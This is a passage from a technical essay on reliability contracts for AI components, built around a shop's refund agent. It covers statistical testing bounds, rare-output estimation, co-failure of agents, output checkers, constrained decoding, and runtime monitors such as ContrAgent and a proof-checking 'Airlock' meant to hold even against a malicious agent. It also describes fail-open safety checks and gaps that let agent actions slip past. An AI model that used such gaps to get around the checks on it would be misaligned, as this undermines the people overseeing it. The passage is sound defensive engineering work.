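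The exception is a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. The refund component is closer to this case than to a flight controller. For a 99 percent chance of a year without any overpayment, the shop needed a violation probability of one in 12 million, which would take 36 million tests without a violation to show. At five seconds each, with 1,000 running at once, the tests would take about 50 hours.

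But the shop receives only 120,000 refund requests a year, so collecting 36 million different ones would take 300 years. If it replayed one year's requests 300 times each, it would again be repeating a small set of inputs, and its evidence about unseen wordings would support a bound of about one in 40,000. It could have a language model write millions of new messages, but the bound would then apply to that model's messages, not the customers'.

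### Estimating rare outputs

Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Some extrapolate from the riskiest test inputs, and others sample from a changed distribution in which the output is common.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the riskiest query in a much larger set. They first estimate, for every test query, the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against the score. Extreme value theory suggests that these points lie close to a straight line, so they extend the line to predict the highest score in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, in tests on dangerous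 chemistry and biology questions, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over all their test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and it depends heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because it takes little compute to calculate.

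Importance sampling attacks that cost. The tester builds an altered model q that produces the violation often, samples from it, and weights every violation by how much less likely the original model p was to write the same text:

estimate = average of p(y)/q(y) over all samples, counting runs without a violation as zero.

Suppose overpayments have a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every overpayment. In 500 samples from the altered model, the tester sees about 50 overpayments, each with a weight of 0.001. Averaged over all 500 samples, the weights give an estimate of about 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would most likely have contained no overpayments.

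Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting the original's internal activations towards harmful answers. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also measured how much a greedy test can miss. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 samples for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

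Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much smaller probabilities. They train the altered model to produce the rare event while a penalty keeps it close to the original. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate separately, such as the appearance of a certain token in a text of 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on the small model GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed 92 million. The gain was still more than 800-fold after they included the computation used for training. When three tokens had to appear, the gain fell to at most 35-fold, and for the most common of these events the method needed far more computation than plain sampling.

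An overpayment resembles the harder case because the component can write an excessive amount in many ways. An altered model might learn to write "100" and never "one hundred". Its weights would then look steady and the estimate reliable, even though the estimate left out a whole class of violations. Yang and colleagues warn that even a good score on their measure of weight stability can't rule this out.

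Other estimators deal with greedy decoding, where a rare input has to trigger the output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies this setting. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested estimators on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Those that search through possible texts often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which would be dangerous to use in a contract. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate. Their own method splits the rare event into a chain of more likely steps, so that a probability of one in a million becomes, for example, six steps of one in ten. It had less bias in most comparisons, but the activation-based method did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. All the models tested had at most four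 layers.

A shop that runs its own model could use such methods to find weak spots, for instance by comparing the estimated risk of overpayment for different wordings of the voucher instructions. Most of these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activations, which a customer of a commercial provider rarely has. They also produce estimates without confidence bounds. If the shop cannot rule out violations that the altered model never produces, only samples from the unaltered model count as evidence against them, and bounding the violation probability by ε at 95 percent confidence again takes about 3/ε tests without a violation.

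## Combining the contracts of several components

In the classical theory, engineers can connect two components if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. This condition is not enough when contracts include violation probabilities, because a component can keep its guarantee on every run and still send the next component a different mix of inputs from the one in that component's tests.

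Suppose the shop adds a second AI component that confirms each refund by email. Its contract assumes r ≤ T and guarantees that the email states the right amount. The supplier tested it on refunds that clerks had granted. Full refunds made up 98 percent of these, and the emails about them were always right. The other 2 percent were partial refunds, and 5 percent of the emails about them gave the order total instead of the refund. The violation probability was therefore 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

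The shop's refund component grants partial refunds in 40 percent of cases. Even if every refund satisfies r ≤ T, so that the email component's assumption holds on every run, 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percent, of the emails are wrong. That is 20 times the rate in the contract, because partial refunds are 20 times as common as in the supplier's test. Neither supplier broke a promise, because R1 does not limit the share of partial refunds and the figure of 0.001 applied only to the clerks' mix.

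The shop can fix this by testing the email component on the amounts that the refund component outputs. But the result then depends on both components. If an updated refund component grants more partial refunds, more emails will be wrong even though nobody has changed the email component. The suppliers can therefore no longer work in isolation, and being able to do so was the main attraction of classical contracts.

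To keep them separate, the shop could cap the share of partial refunds in the refund component's contract, for instance at 5 percent. At most 0.25 percent of emails would then be wrong, as long as this share is the only difference that matters. A per-input bound on the email component would hold for any mix of refunds, but here it could not be lower than 0.05. The payment component avoids this problem because it is ordinary code. If the shop proves that p = r whenever r ≤ T, the proof covers every mix.

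### Sums, products and conditional probabilities

Now suppose the shop has measured each component on the inputs it receives in the complete system. Let pᵢ be the probability that component i keeps its guarantee on a case. Every case with a failure counts towards the failure rate of at least one component, so the share of such cases cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates. For m components, this gives

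P(all keep their guarantees) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) = p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1).

This is the union bound, also called the Fréchet bound. The probability equals this bound when no two components fail on the same case. The probability is highest, equal to the smallest pᵢ, when every failure falls on a case where the least reliable component also fails. If the components fail independently, it is the product of all the pᵢ.

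| Reliabilities | Floor | Independence product | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.941 | 0.97 |
| Four components at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

For the three reliable components, the floor is only 0.001 below the product, so the shop loses almost nothing by not assuming independence. For the four unreliable ones, the floor is zero and therefore useless, because each might fail on a different quarter of the cases, leaving none on which all four succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the floor is zero whenever the average reliability of the m components is at most 1 − 1/m.

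The chain rule gives the exact probability without assuming independence:

P(all keep their guarantees) = P(G1) × P(G2 | G1) × P(G3 | G1 and G2) × …

Each factor is the reliability of one component on the cases where all the earlier ones have kept their guarantees. If the refund component keeps R1 with probability 0.9999, and 98 percent of the emails about those refunds are right, the probability that both succeed is 0.9999 × 0.98, or about 0.980. Multiplying the numbers in the two test reports would instead give 0.9999 × 0.999, or 0.9989. The union bound on the same two numbers also gives 0.9989. It allows for any dependence between failures, but it cannot correct a number that the supplier measured on the wrong distribution.

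To estimate the second factor, the shop runs the refund component, keeps the cases with r ≤ T, and counts the wrong emails among them. If it replaces the email component, it only has to repeat this step and can use stored refunds. If it replaces the refund component, it has to estimate both factors again.

When the shop runs all the components on the same fresh requests, it can skip the chain rule, count the requests on which everything worked, and apply the binomial bound to that count. The separate factors still show which component needs work.

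### Three layers for an AI agent

Bensalem and colleagues base their architecture for AI agents on the chain rule. They divide the safety checks into three layers according to when the necessary information becomes available, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In their example, a carer asks a robot in a care home to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer supervises the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

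They argue that an agent needs at least three such layers, because a check cannot use information that does not exist yet. In their proof, a single program that performs all three checks in turn counts as three layers with hidden boundaries, so in practice they are arguing for making the boundaries visible to auditors. The argument also fits a robot better than a refund service, which has no movements to supervise.

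In their example, the layers have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the floor is 0.77 and the independence product is 0.787. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two layers may do better on the plans they receive. With conditional reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 0.857. Whether this filtering helps has to be measured in each deployment.

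A weak layer limits the reliability of the whole system. If the operational layer's reliability drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the floor on system reliability falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

One of their formulas needs a correction. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, for all three pairs, to the floor and presents the sum as a better lower bound. The exact probability is

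1 − (sum of the three failure rates) + (sum of the three pair probabilities) − P(all three fail).

Without the last term, the formula gives an upper bound, which is 0.830 in the example, compared with the exact value of 0.826. Adding any two of the three pair probabilities, instead of all three, gives a lower bound, because the chance that all three layers fail is no larger than the pair probability left out. With a probability of 0.02 for each pair, this lower bound is 0.81. The chain rule is also exact, but it gives 0.857 instead of 0.826 because the example's inputs are inconsistent with one another.

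### Why shared failures help a chain and hurt a backup

Co-failure means that two components break their guarantees on the same case. If this happens more often than independence predicts, whether it matters to the shop depends on how it has connected the components. Let c be the amount by which the probability that both keep their guarantees exceeds the independence product:

P(both keep) = p₁p₂ + c.

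The probability that both fail is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both keep), which works out as

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c.

Both formulas contain the same c, which statisticians call the covariance. Components are in series if the system needs all of them to succeed, as with the refund and its email. A positive c makes such a system more reliable than the product, so the product is a cautious estimate. Components are redundant if the system fails only when all of them fail, and a positive c then makes the system less reliable than independence predicts.

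If two components each fail on 10 percent of cases and their failures are independent, a series system fails on 19 percent of cases and a redundant one on 1 percent. If the components always fail on the same cases, both systems fail on 10 percent. The series system is then more reliable than it would be under independence, and the backup in the redundant system adds no reliability.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that when one language model runs several of their layers, calculations that assume independence become too pessimistic but stay valid. This is correct for their formula, which requires all three layers to keep their guarantees. But engineers also add layers so that one can catch what another misses. If the shop relies on an AI reviewer to stop wrong refunds, running the reviewer and the refund component on the same model makes it more likely that a wrong refund gets past both.

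### How often agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured co-failure in a preregistered experiment, fixing the hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the results. In each of the 18,000 missions, one agent did part of a retail or finance task and handed it to another. The tasks included applying a refund policy, checking transaction limits and adding a required disclaimer. Code scored every result, so no AI judge could make the agents' failures look alike.

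The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor (Google's Gemma 3 12B) in the rest.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with a failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
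| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing after the first fails with its odds of failing after the first succeeds. In the same-model missions, these odds were about 12 to 1 after a failure and 1 to 69 after a success.

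Changing the model clearly reduced the association. The same happened in smaller experiments with two other arrangements, one in which two agents worked in parallel and one in which three agents voted. In a handoff, the first agent's failure can spoil the second agent's input, but the agents in these other arrangements never saw each other's output, so spoiled input cannot be the whole explanation.

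Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect. The share of missions where both models failed was higher with a different vendor (79.4 percent against 73.6), but this comparison is misleading because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers the same-vendor share. A difference in failure rates distorts the odds ratio less, and the gap between the odds ratios of 131 and 107 is within the range of chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that co-failure would fall at each step, and they report that the vendor step did not support this. They decided to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data, but on all five of their statistics, two copies of one model fail together more than two different models do.

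They also checked whether anything other than the choice of model had changed between the groups. In the voting arrangement, two of the three agents used Mistral Small throughout, so the association between those two should not have changed. It stayed the same in all 15 comparisons between groups.

The experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more or less capable one. It included only one alternative from the same vendor and one from another, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. Even models from different vendors failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some tasks are hard for every model, and changing models cannot remove that difficulty.

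The table also shows that multiplying the agents' individual rates can underestimate or overestimate a system's reliability. With the same model in both roles, both agents succeeded on 59.7 percent of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38.1 percent. The product therefore underestimates the reliability of this handoff, which needs both agents. If the agents had been redundant, so that either one's success was enough, the system would have failed on 36.3 percent of missions, not the 14.6 percent predicted by multiplying their failure rates. Voting may not help much either. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that if two of three agents must succeed and each fails 39 percent of the time, the vote fails about 37 percent of the time under a joint distribution consistent with the measured associations.

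The shop's components fail far less often than these agents. The closest evidence for such low failure rates comes from another 1,901 missions with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, which failed 33 times. The second agent failed on all 33 of those missions and on 80 others. Both agents failed on 29 percent of the missions where at least one failed. That is far below the earlier 90 percent, but 33 joint failures is still many more than the roughly two expected if the agents failed independently. The first agent again handed its work to the second, so bad input may explain many of the joint failures.

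Suppose the refund component breaks R2 on 2 percent of requests, and a reviewer missed 5 percent of the wrong refunds in its own test. Multiplying these rates suggests that a wrong refund gets through on 0.1 percent of requests. But if the reviewer misses half of this component's errors, the true figure is 1 percent. The shop should therefore use a different model for the reviewer than for the refund component and, as with a grader, test the reviewer on that component's errors.

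### A floor from partial measurements

A test team may not be able to run all components together, but may have records of single components and small groups. Records of groups can raise the floor a great deal. Suppose each of three components succeeds on 60 percent of cases, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5 percent. From the single rates alone, the union bound gives a floor of zero. With the pairs, the team can look only at the cases where the first component succeeds. The second also succeeds on 46.5 percent of all cases, and so does the third. These two groups of cases have to fit within the 60 percent where the first component succeeds, so they overlap on at least

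0.465 + 0.465 − 0.60 = 0.33

of all cases. All three components therefore succeed at least 33 percent of the time, while the independence product is only 21.6 percent.

For larger groups, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the worst case with a linear program. Four components, for example, have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns. The measured success rates of single components, pairs and triples are sums of these unknowns, so they serve as linear constraints. The program finds the lowest probability that all four components succeed, consistent with the measurements. To allow for sampling error, the method replaces each measured rate with a binomial confidence interval and divides α among the intervals.

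In a test on 717 missions with four agents using the same model, the rates for single agents and pairs gave a certified floor of 0.2455 on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the rates for triples raised the floor to 0.4116. All four agents actually succeeded on 0.533 of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, because treating the measured rates as exact would have narrowed the possible range to between 0.527 and 0.534.

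All four agents in this experiment worked on the same missions, so the ordinary binomial method can also be applied directly to the number of missions where all four succeeded. It gives a lower bound of about 0.50. The linear program is therefore useful mainly when nobody has run the complete system. It also becomes impractical for long chains, because the number of patterns doubles with each component and reaches about 10¹⁵ for fifty components.

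A confidence bound calculated from a fitted statistical model of the dependence can be wrong much more often than its stated level implies. Bhardwaj and colleagues show this with the three components from the example above. The Gaussian copula, a common model, estimates that all three succeed 39.2 percent of the time, but for another distribution with exactly the same single and pair rates, the true value is 33.0 percent. When they drew data from that distribution, the copula's "95 percent" lower bound was correct in 36 percent of trials with 250 missions and in only 1 percent with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The floor from the linear program was correct in every trial.

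### Rules for probabilistic automata

Computer scientists have exact rules for combining probabilistic contracts when they have a complete model of each component. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give the example of a sender that broadcasts messages to a receiver through a channel:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
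2. If collisions have probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the broadcast has probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

By an established rule, these statements imply that the complete system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. We don't have to multiply the probabilities, because each assumption is a statement about a probability. This also solves the problem with the shop's emails. The channel's contract must hold for every sender that keeps the probability of a collision below 0.1, whatever else that sender does, so connecting a new sender cannot invalidate it.

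Proving such a contract requires a probabilistic automaton for each component: a finite list of states, the actions possible in each state, and the probability of each next state. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, allows unknown parameters in the automata, and its rules cover a range of values at once. When two automata take a step together, the theory multiplies their probabilities, so their random draws are independent given their states and actions. Any tendency to fail together has to come from the states. A language model's state would have to include the whole text so far, which rules the method out in practice.

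The rules also have theoretical limits. Mertens and colleagues show that they do not carry over directly when, for example, an unknown probability can take any value in a range but stays fixed for the whole run.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Most systems contain some parts that engineers can prove correct and others they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines both kinds of evidence. Bensalem and colleagues call it the closest available blueprint for estimating their own bounds.

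The user writes a program that generates random situations, such as roads with different weather and traffic. Together with a simulator, this program defines one distribution of complete runs, and every contract in the argument refers to it. The user can support each contract in one of three ways. Simulated tests give a binomial lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. A proof checked in Lean gives a probability of 1. The user can also assume a probability and a confidence level, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool uses the union bound to conclude that both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. It multiplies their confidence levels, which is valid if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

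In Vin and colleagues' main example, an automatic brake has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If both the radar and the laser are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, at least two of the three values lie in that range, so the median does too. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35 percent of the situations, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65 percent.

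| Evidence after 8 hours of simulation | Distance measurement | Brakes (assumed) | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in all conditions | 92.55% | 99.00% | 91.55% |
| Proof where both sensors have guarantees, tests elsewhere | 95.59% | 99.00% | 94.59% |

Both results for the whole system have a confidence level of 99.8 percent, the product of two 99.9 percent levels. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the proof gave a better bound than 8 hours without it. Vin and colleagues describe the first row as testing the system as a monolith, but both rows use the same assumption about the brakes and differ only in the evidence for the distance measurement.

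In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and here the baseline tests the whole system at once. In 8 hours, the baseline simulated 1,752 flights without a violation, which gives a lower bound of 99.61 percent. The combined method simulated 1,738 flights in the difficult conditions, also without a violation. It counted another 1,980 situations as successes without simulating them, based on proofs and on assumptions about the drone's sensors and motors. This brought its total to 3,718 cases, which gives a higher bound of 99.81 percent. Writing the proofs for the brake by hand took significant time, but an AI coding agent wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so using the agent does not weaken the result.

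These bounds depend heavily on the assumptions. Vin and colleagues treat the manufacturers' guarantees as certain, and their results apply to the simulator, not to a real road. The 99 percent for the brakes must also hold in the situations where this car brakes. If the supplier tested the brakes on dry roads and the car brakes hardest in the rain, the calculation has the same fault as the one for the clerks' refunds.

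The shop can build its argument in the same way. Suppose it improves the email component until the upper bound on its violation probability is 0.001 for amounts that the refund component outputs, and the bound for R1 is 0.0001. The payment component's guarantee is proven, so it adds nothing to the failure rate. All three components therefore keep their guarantees on at least 99.89 percent of requests. If both test results have a confidence level of 95 percent and come from separate requests, their combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3 percent. If the shop used the same requests for both tests, it has to add the two values of α instead, which leaves 90 percent.

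## Keeping a yes-or-no guarantee by checking outputs

The shop does not have to accept even a 0.0001 chance of an overpayment. It can put a checker between the refund component and the payment component. A checker is ordinary code that tests each output and blocks it if it fails. For R1, the checker needs three steps:

1. Read the component's reply as a number r. If it is not a number, send the request to staff.
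2. If r is at least 0 and at most T, pass r to the payment component.
3. Otherwise, send the request to staff.

Amounts reach the payment component only through step 2, so every amount it receives is at most T. This argument covers every order, message and random draw. R1 is false as a pointwise guarantee for the model alone, but it is true for the model and the checker together. (A run that goes to staff also satisfies R1, because the system pays nothing.)

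This makes a strong case against using probabilistic contracts at all. Supporting a violation probability of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 test requests with no violations, and the result applies to only one input distribution and one model version. The checker works for any mix of requests, any model and any attacker, and nobody has to test the model. Engineers could therefore treat the model as an untrusted source of proposals and write every important requirement into the code around it, without ever estimating a violation probability. The payment component's assumption would hold on every run, and the classical composition formula would again give p ≤ T.

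### Checks that let errors through

Even a short checker can have gaps. Floating-point numbers include the value NaN ("not a number"), for which r > T and r ≤ T are both false, so code that blocks a refund only when r > T lets NaN through. Paying only when r ≤ T prevents this. An overpayment can also get past the check if the checker reads "1.000" as one euro and the payment component reads it as a thousand. The checker should therefore pass on the number it compared, not the model's text.

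The shop could lower an excessive amount to T instead of blocking it. That satisfies R1, but if the policy grants 9 euros and the component writes 900, a customer with a 90-euro order gets 90 euros. An excessive amount suggests the component misread the case, so a person should review the case.

Leoveanu-Condrei describes a fuller validation process. Code checks the input, the model writes an output, and code checks the output's type and postconditions. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The guarantee depends on what the program returns if the last attempt fails. It can return a safe default, or it can return the model's raw output so that a failed check never stops the system. If it returns the raw output, validation makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

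A check fails open if an error in it lets the action go ahead. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* gives an example from the coding agent Gemini CLI. An optional safety feature uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The surrounding code can return in six ways, and five of them allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty or unreadable and when the request to the model fails.

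### Limiting what the component can output

Grammar-constrained decoding blocks tokens while the model is writing, whereas a checker tests the finished output. A grammar formally describes the permitted texts. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes a method in which the decoder accepts a token only if the text, with that token added, can still be completed into a permitted one. The decoder then samples from the accepted tokens.

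Suppose the grammar for the voucher order permits whole numbers from 0 to 90, and the model writes one digit at a time. After 9, it may only write 0 or stop, because 91 to 99 are too large. After two digits, it must stop. R1 then holds at any temperature and with any seed. Unlike top-k truncation, a grammar describes the finished text, so it covers every spelling of an amount.

A fixed grammar for JSON, a common data format, would ensure only that the output has a number in the right place, so the grammar has to change with the order total. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines a separate set of permitted texts for each input.

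Restricting the decoder can also turn an obvious error into a hidden one. Suppose the model is about to write 100. It writes 1 and 0, the decoder forces it to stop, and the customer gets 10 euros. This satisfies R1 but breaks R2, and nobody notices because 10 is a valid amount. A checker would have blocked the 100 and sent the case to staff, so it is the better choice for R1.

Training models to work under a grammar can reduce the loss of quality. In *GrammarRL* (2026), this training improved greedy decoding under the same grammars by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks and three model sizes. Speed is also less of an obstacle than it was. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes the list of accepted tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster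 for JSON.

The shop can also make an overpayment impossible by having the component output a list of damaged items instead of an amount. Ordinary code would then add up what the customer paid for those items. If the code counts each item once and no price is negative, the sum cannot exceed the order total, so R1 holds whatever list the model writes. However, this design rules out some legitimate refunds, such as 20 euros for a scratch on a vase that the customer keeps.

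If the agent can issue gift cards as well as refunds, a check on refunds alone does not limit what it gives away. The shop can add a check on gift cards or remove the agent's tool for issuing them.

### Rules about a whole session

Two refunds of 90 euros on the same 90-euro order each satisfy r ≤ T, but together they pay out 180. To prevent this, a checker has to take earlier actions into account. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a program, ContrAgent, that enforces such rules in three steps:

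1. An engineer, often with help from a language model, writes each rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule refers only to facts that code can evaluate, such as which tool the agent calls, with what amount and how many times.
2. Software turns the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that changes state after each event.
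3. Before a tool call runs, ContrAgent evaluates the facts and advances the automaton. If it finds that no continuation could satisfy the rule, it rejects the call and tells the agent why.

In one example, a rule requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. An agent with approval proposes a refund of 50 dollars, and ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. The check uses no language model, so the same events always lead to the same verdict.

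This works only for safety properties, which are rules whose violations happen at a definite point in a run and cannot be undone later. "The agent eventually sends a confirmation after each refund" is not a safety property, because the agent can always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent can remind the agent to send it, and records a violation if the session ends before the agent does. A stricter rule would require the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund. ContrAgent can then block every other action, but the session can still end before the agent sends the confirmation.

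In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a hotel. The policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
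| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. But the share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90 to 68 percent. Code can enforce a rule whatever the model does, but the amount of useful work completed still depends on the model.

A guarantee on each written rule also doesn't cover unsafe behavior that no rule prohibits. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by various models, the rules caught only about 75 percent of them. Correcting the most influential fact in the records raised this by 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from gaps in the rules rather than misread events.

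### Proofs before each action

Some constraints are hard to turn into a rule about individual calls. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make the agent prove that each call is safe. The parties to a contract first write down a constraint C that must always hold, and a model of what each tool can do. The agent then submits every tool call with a proof. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The statement to prove is roughly this:

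For every state that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the tool's model covers the call, and C holds in every state the call can lead to.

Suppose the shop limits refunds to 5,000 euros a day, including the payment provider's fees. The total so far is 4,850 euros, and the agent proposes a refund of 90. If the tool's model allows a fee of up to 2 euros, the new total is at most 4,942, so the agent can prove that the call respects the limit. But if the agent has no record of the refunds that staff made today, only an upper bound of 100 euros on them, the total could reach 5,042. No proof then exists and the call does not run, even if staff made no refunds.

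Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds at every moment while the contract is active, even if the agent is malicious, and they checked their proofs in Lean. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models include everything the tools can do, and that the Airlock runs as specified and keeps C true when it acts by itself. It also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock.

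We can conclude that people are safe only if we also assume that the recorded state describes the world correctly and that C expresses what the parties want. In an example from the paper, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy every clause and book a useless trip. The shop's simple checker relies on similar assumptions. If the order record leaves out a voucher, the checker compares r with the wrong total and lets an overpayment through.

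For matters that no formula captures, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. If the shop did this for R2, the Airlock could guarantee that the expert approved every refund, but not that every refund matched the policy. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that how someone presents the evidence can influence an expert.

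They leave the practical evaluation for later, including whether agents can find the proofs in time. The shop doesn't need proofs for R1, because comparing two numbers is enough. Proofs would be more useful for constraints like the daily limit, where the outcome of a call is uncertain and part of the state is hidden.

Proofs about ordinary code are also getting easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models well because a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model can try again. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries do not cause crashes under stated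 conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger.

These proofs cover only the stated properties and inputs, for single-threaded programs in a modelled Linux environment. The Ethereum Foundation's notes on its own verification project list what such proofs assume to be correct, including the specification, the software that translates the program into the proof language, and the theorem statements. A shop that wants a proof of its checker and payment component can expect to pay less than it would have a few years ago, but someone still has to read the theorem statements.

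### What developers check today

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, from October 2026, examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. AI agents extracted the constraints that the surrounding code places on each call, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 5,017 constraints, code checked 70.5 percent, and another 7.6 percent were impossible to violate. The remaining constraints, about 22 percent, appeared only in the prompt.

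In 27 of the systems, the researchers found 268 prompt-only constraints that code could have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list. One financial agent prompts its model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

The researchers also had an AI agent that had not seen the code derive the constraints each call needs from a description of the call's purpose, and people reviewed the result. By this standard, 63 percent of the 2,699 necessary constraints were missing or incomplete. Although 82 percent of the call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3 percent met every constraint they needed. Other reviewers might list somewhat different constraints, but differences of judgement alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The code usually checked whether a reply had the right form but often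 failed to check whether the proposed action was allowed.

Developers rarely remove capabilities. Only 25 percent of the constraints that should have been impossible to violate actually were impossible to violate. Another 40 percent relied on a code check, and 8 percent relied on the prompt.

The researchers then looked for gaps that could cause harm and triggered 38 of the 60 faults they identified. For each of the 38, they added code to enforce the missing constraint, in patches of 1 to 366 lines. The patches stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed the gap completely in 23. Some of the other 15 required judging meaning, which could not be done with a simple pattern.

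### Refusals and errors of judgement

The checker catches few violations of R2, because code cannot decide whether an output satisfies it. Suppose the component gets 200 of 10,000 refunds wrong, and one of those 200 exceeds the order total. The checker blocks that one, but the shop still pays the other 199.

A checker also turns violations into refusals. If the component proposes an excessive amount once in 10,000 requests, the checker sends that request to staff. A checker that blocked every refund would satisfy R1 but be useless. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a very cautious layer in their own architecture could likewise block every action. The contract therefore needs a second line that limits how often the system refuses, expressed as a probability over the input distribution D.

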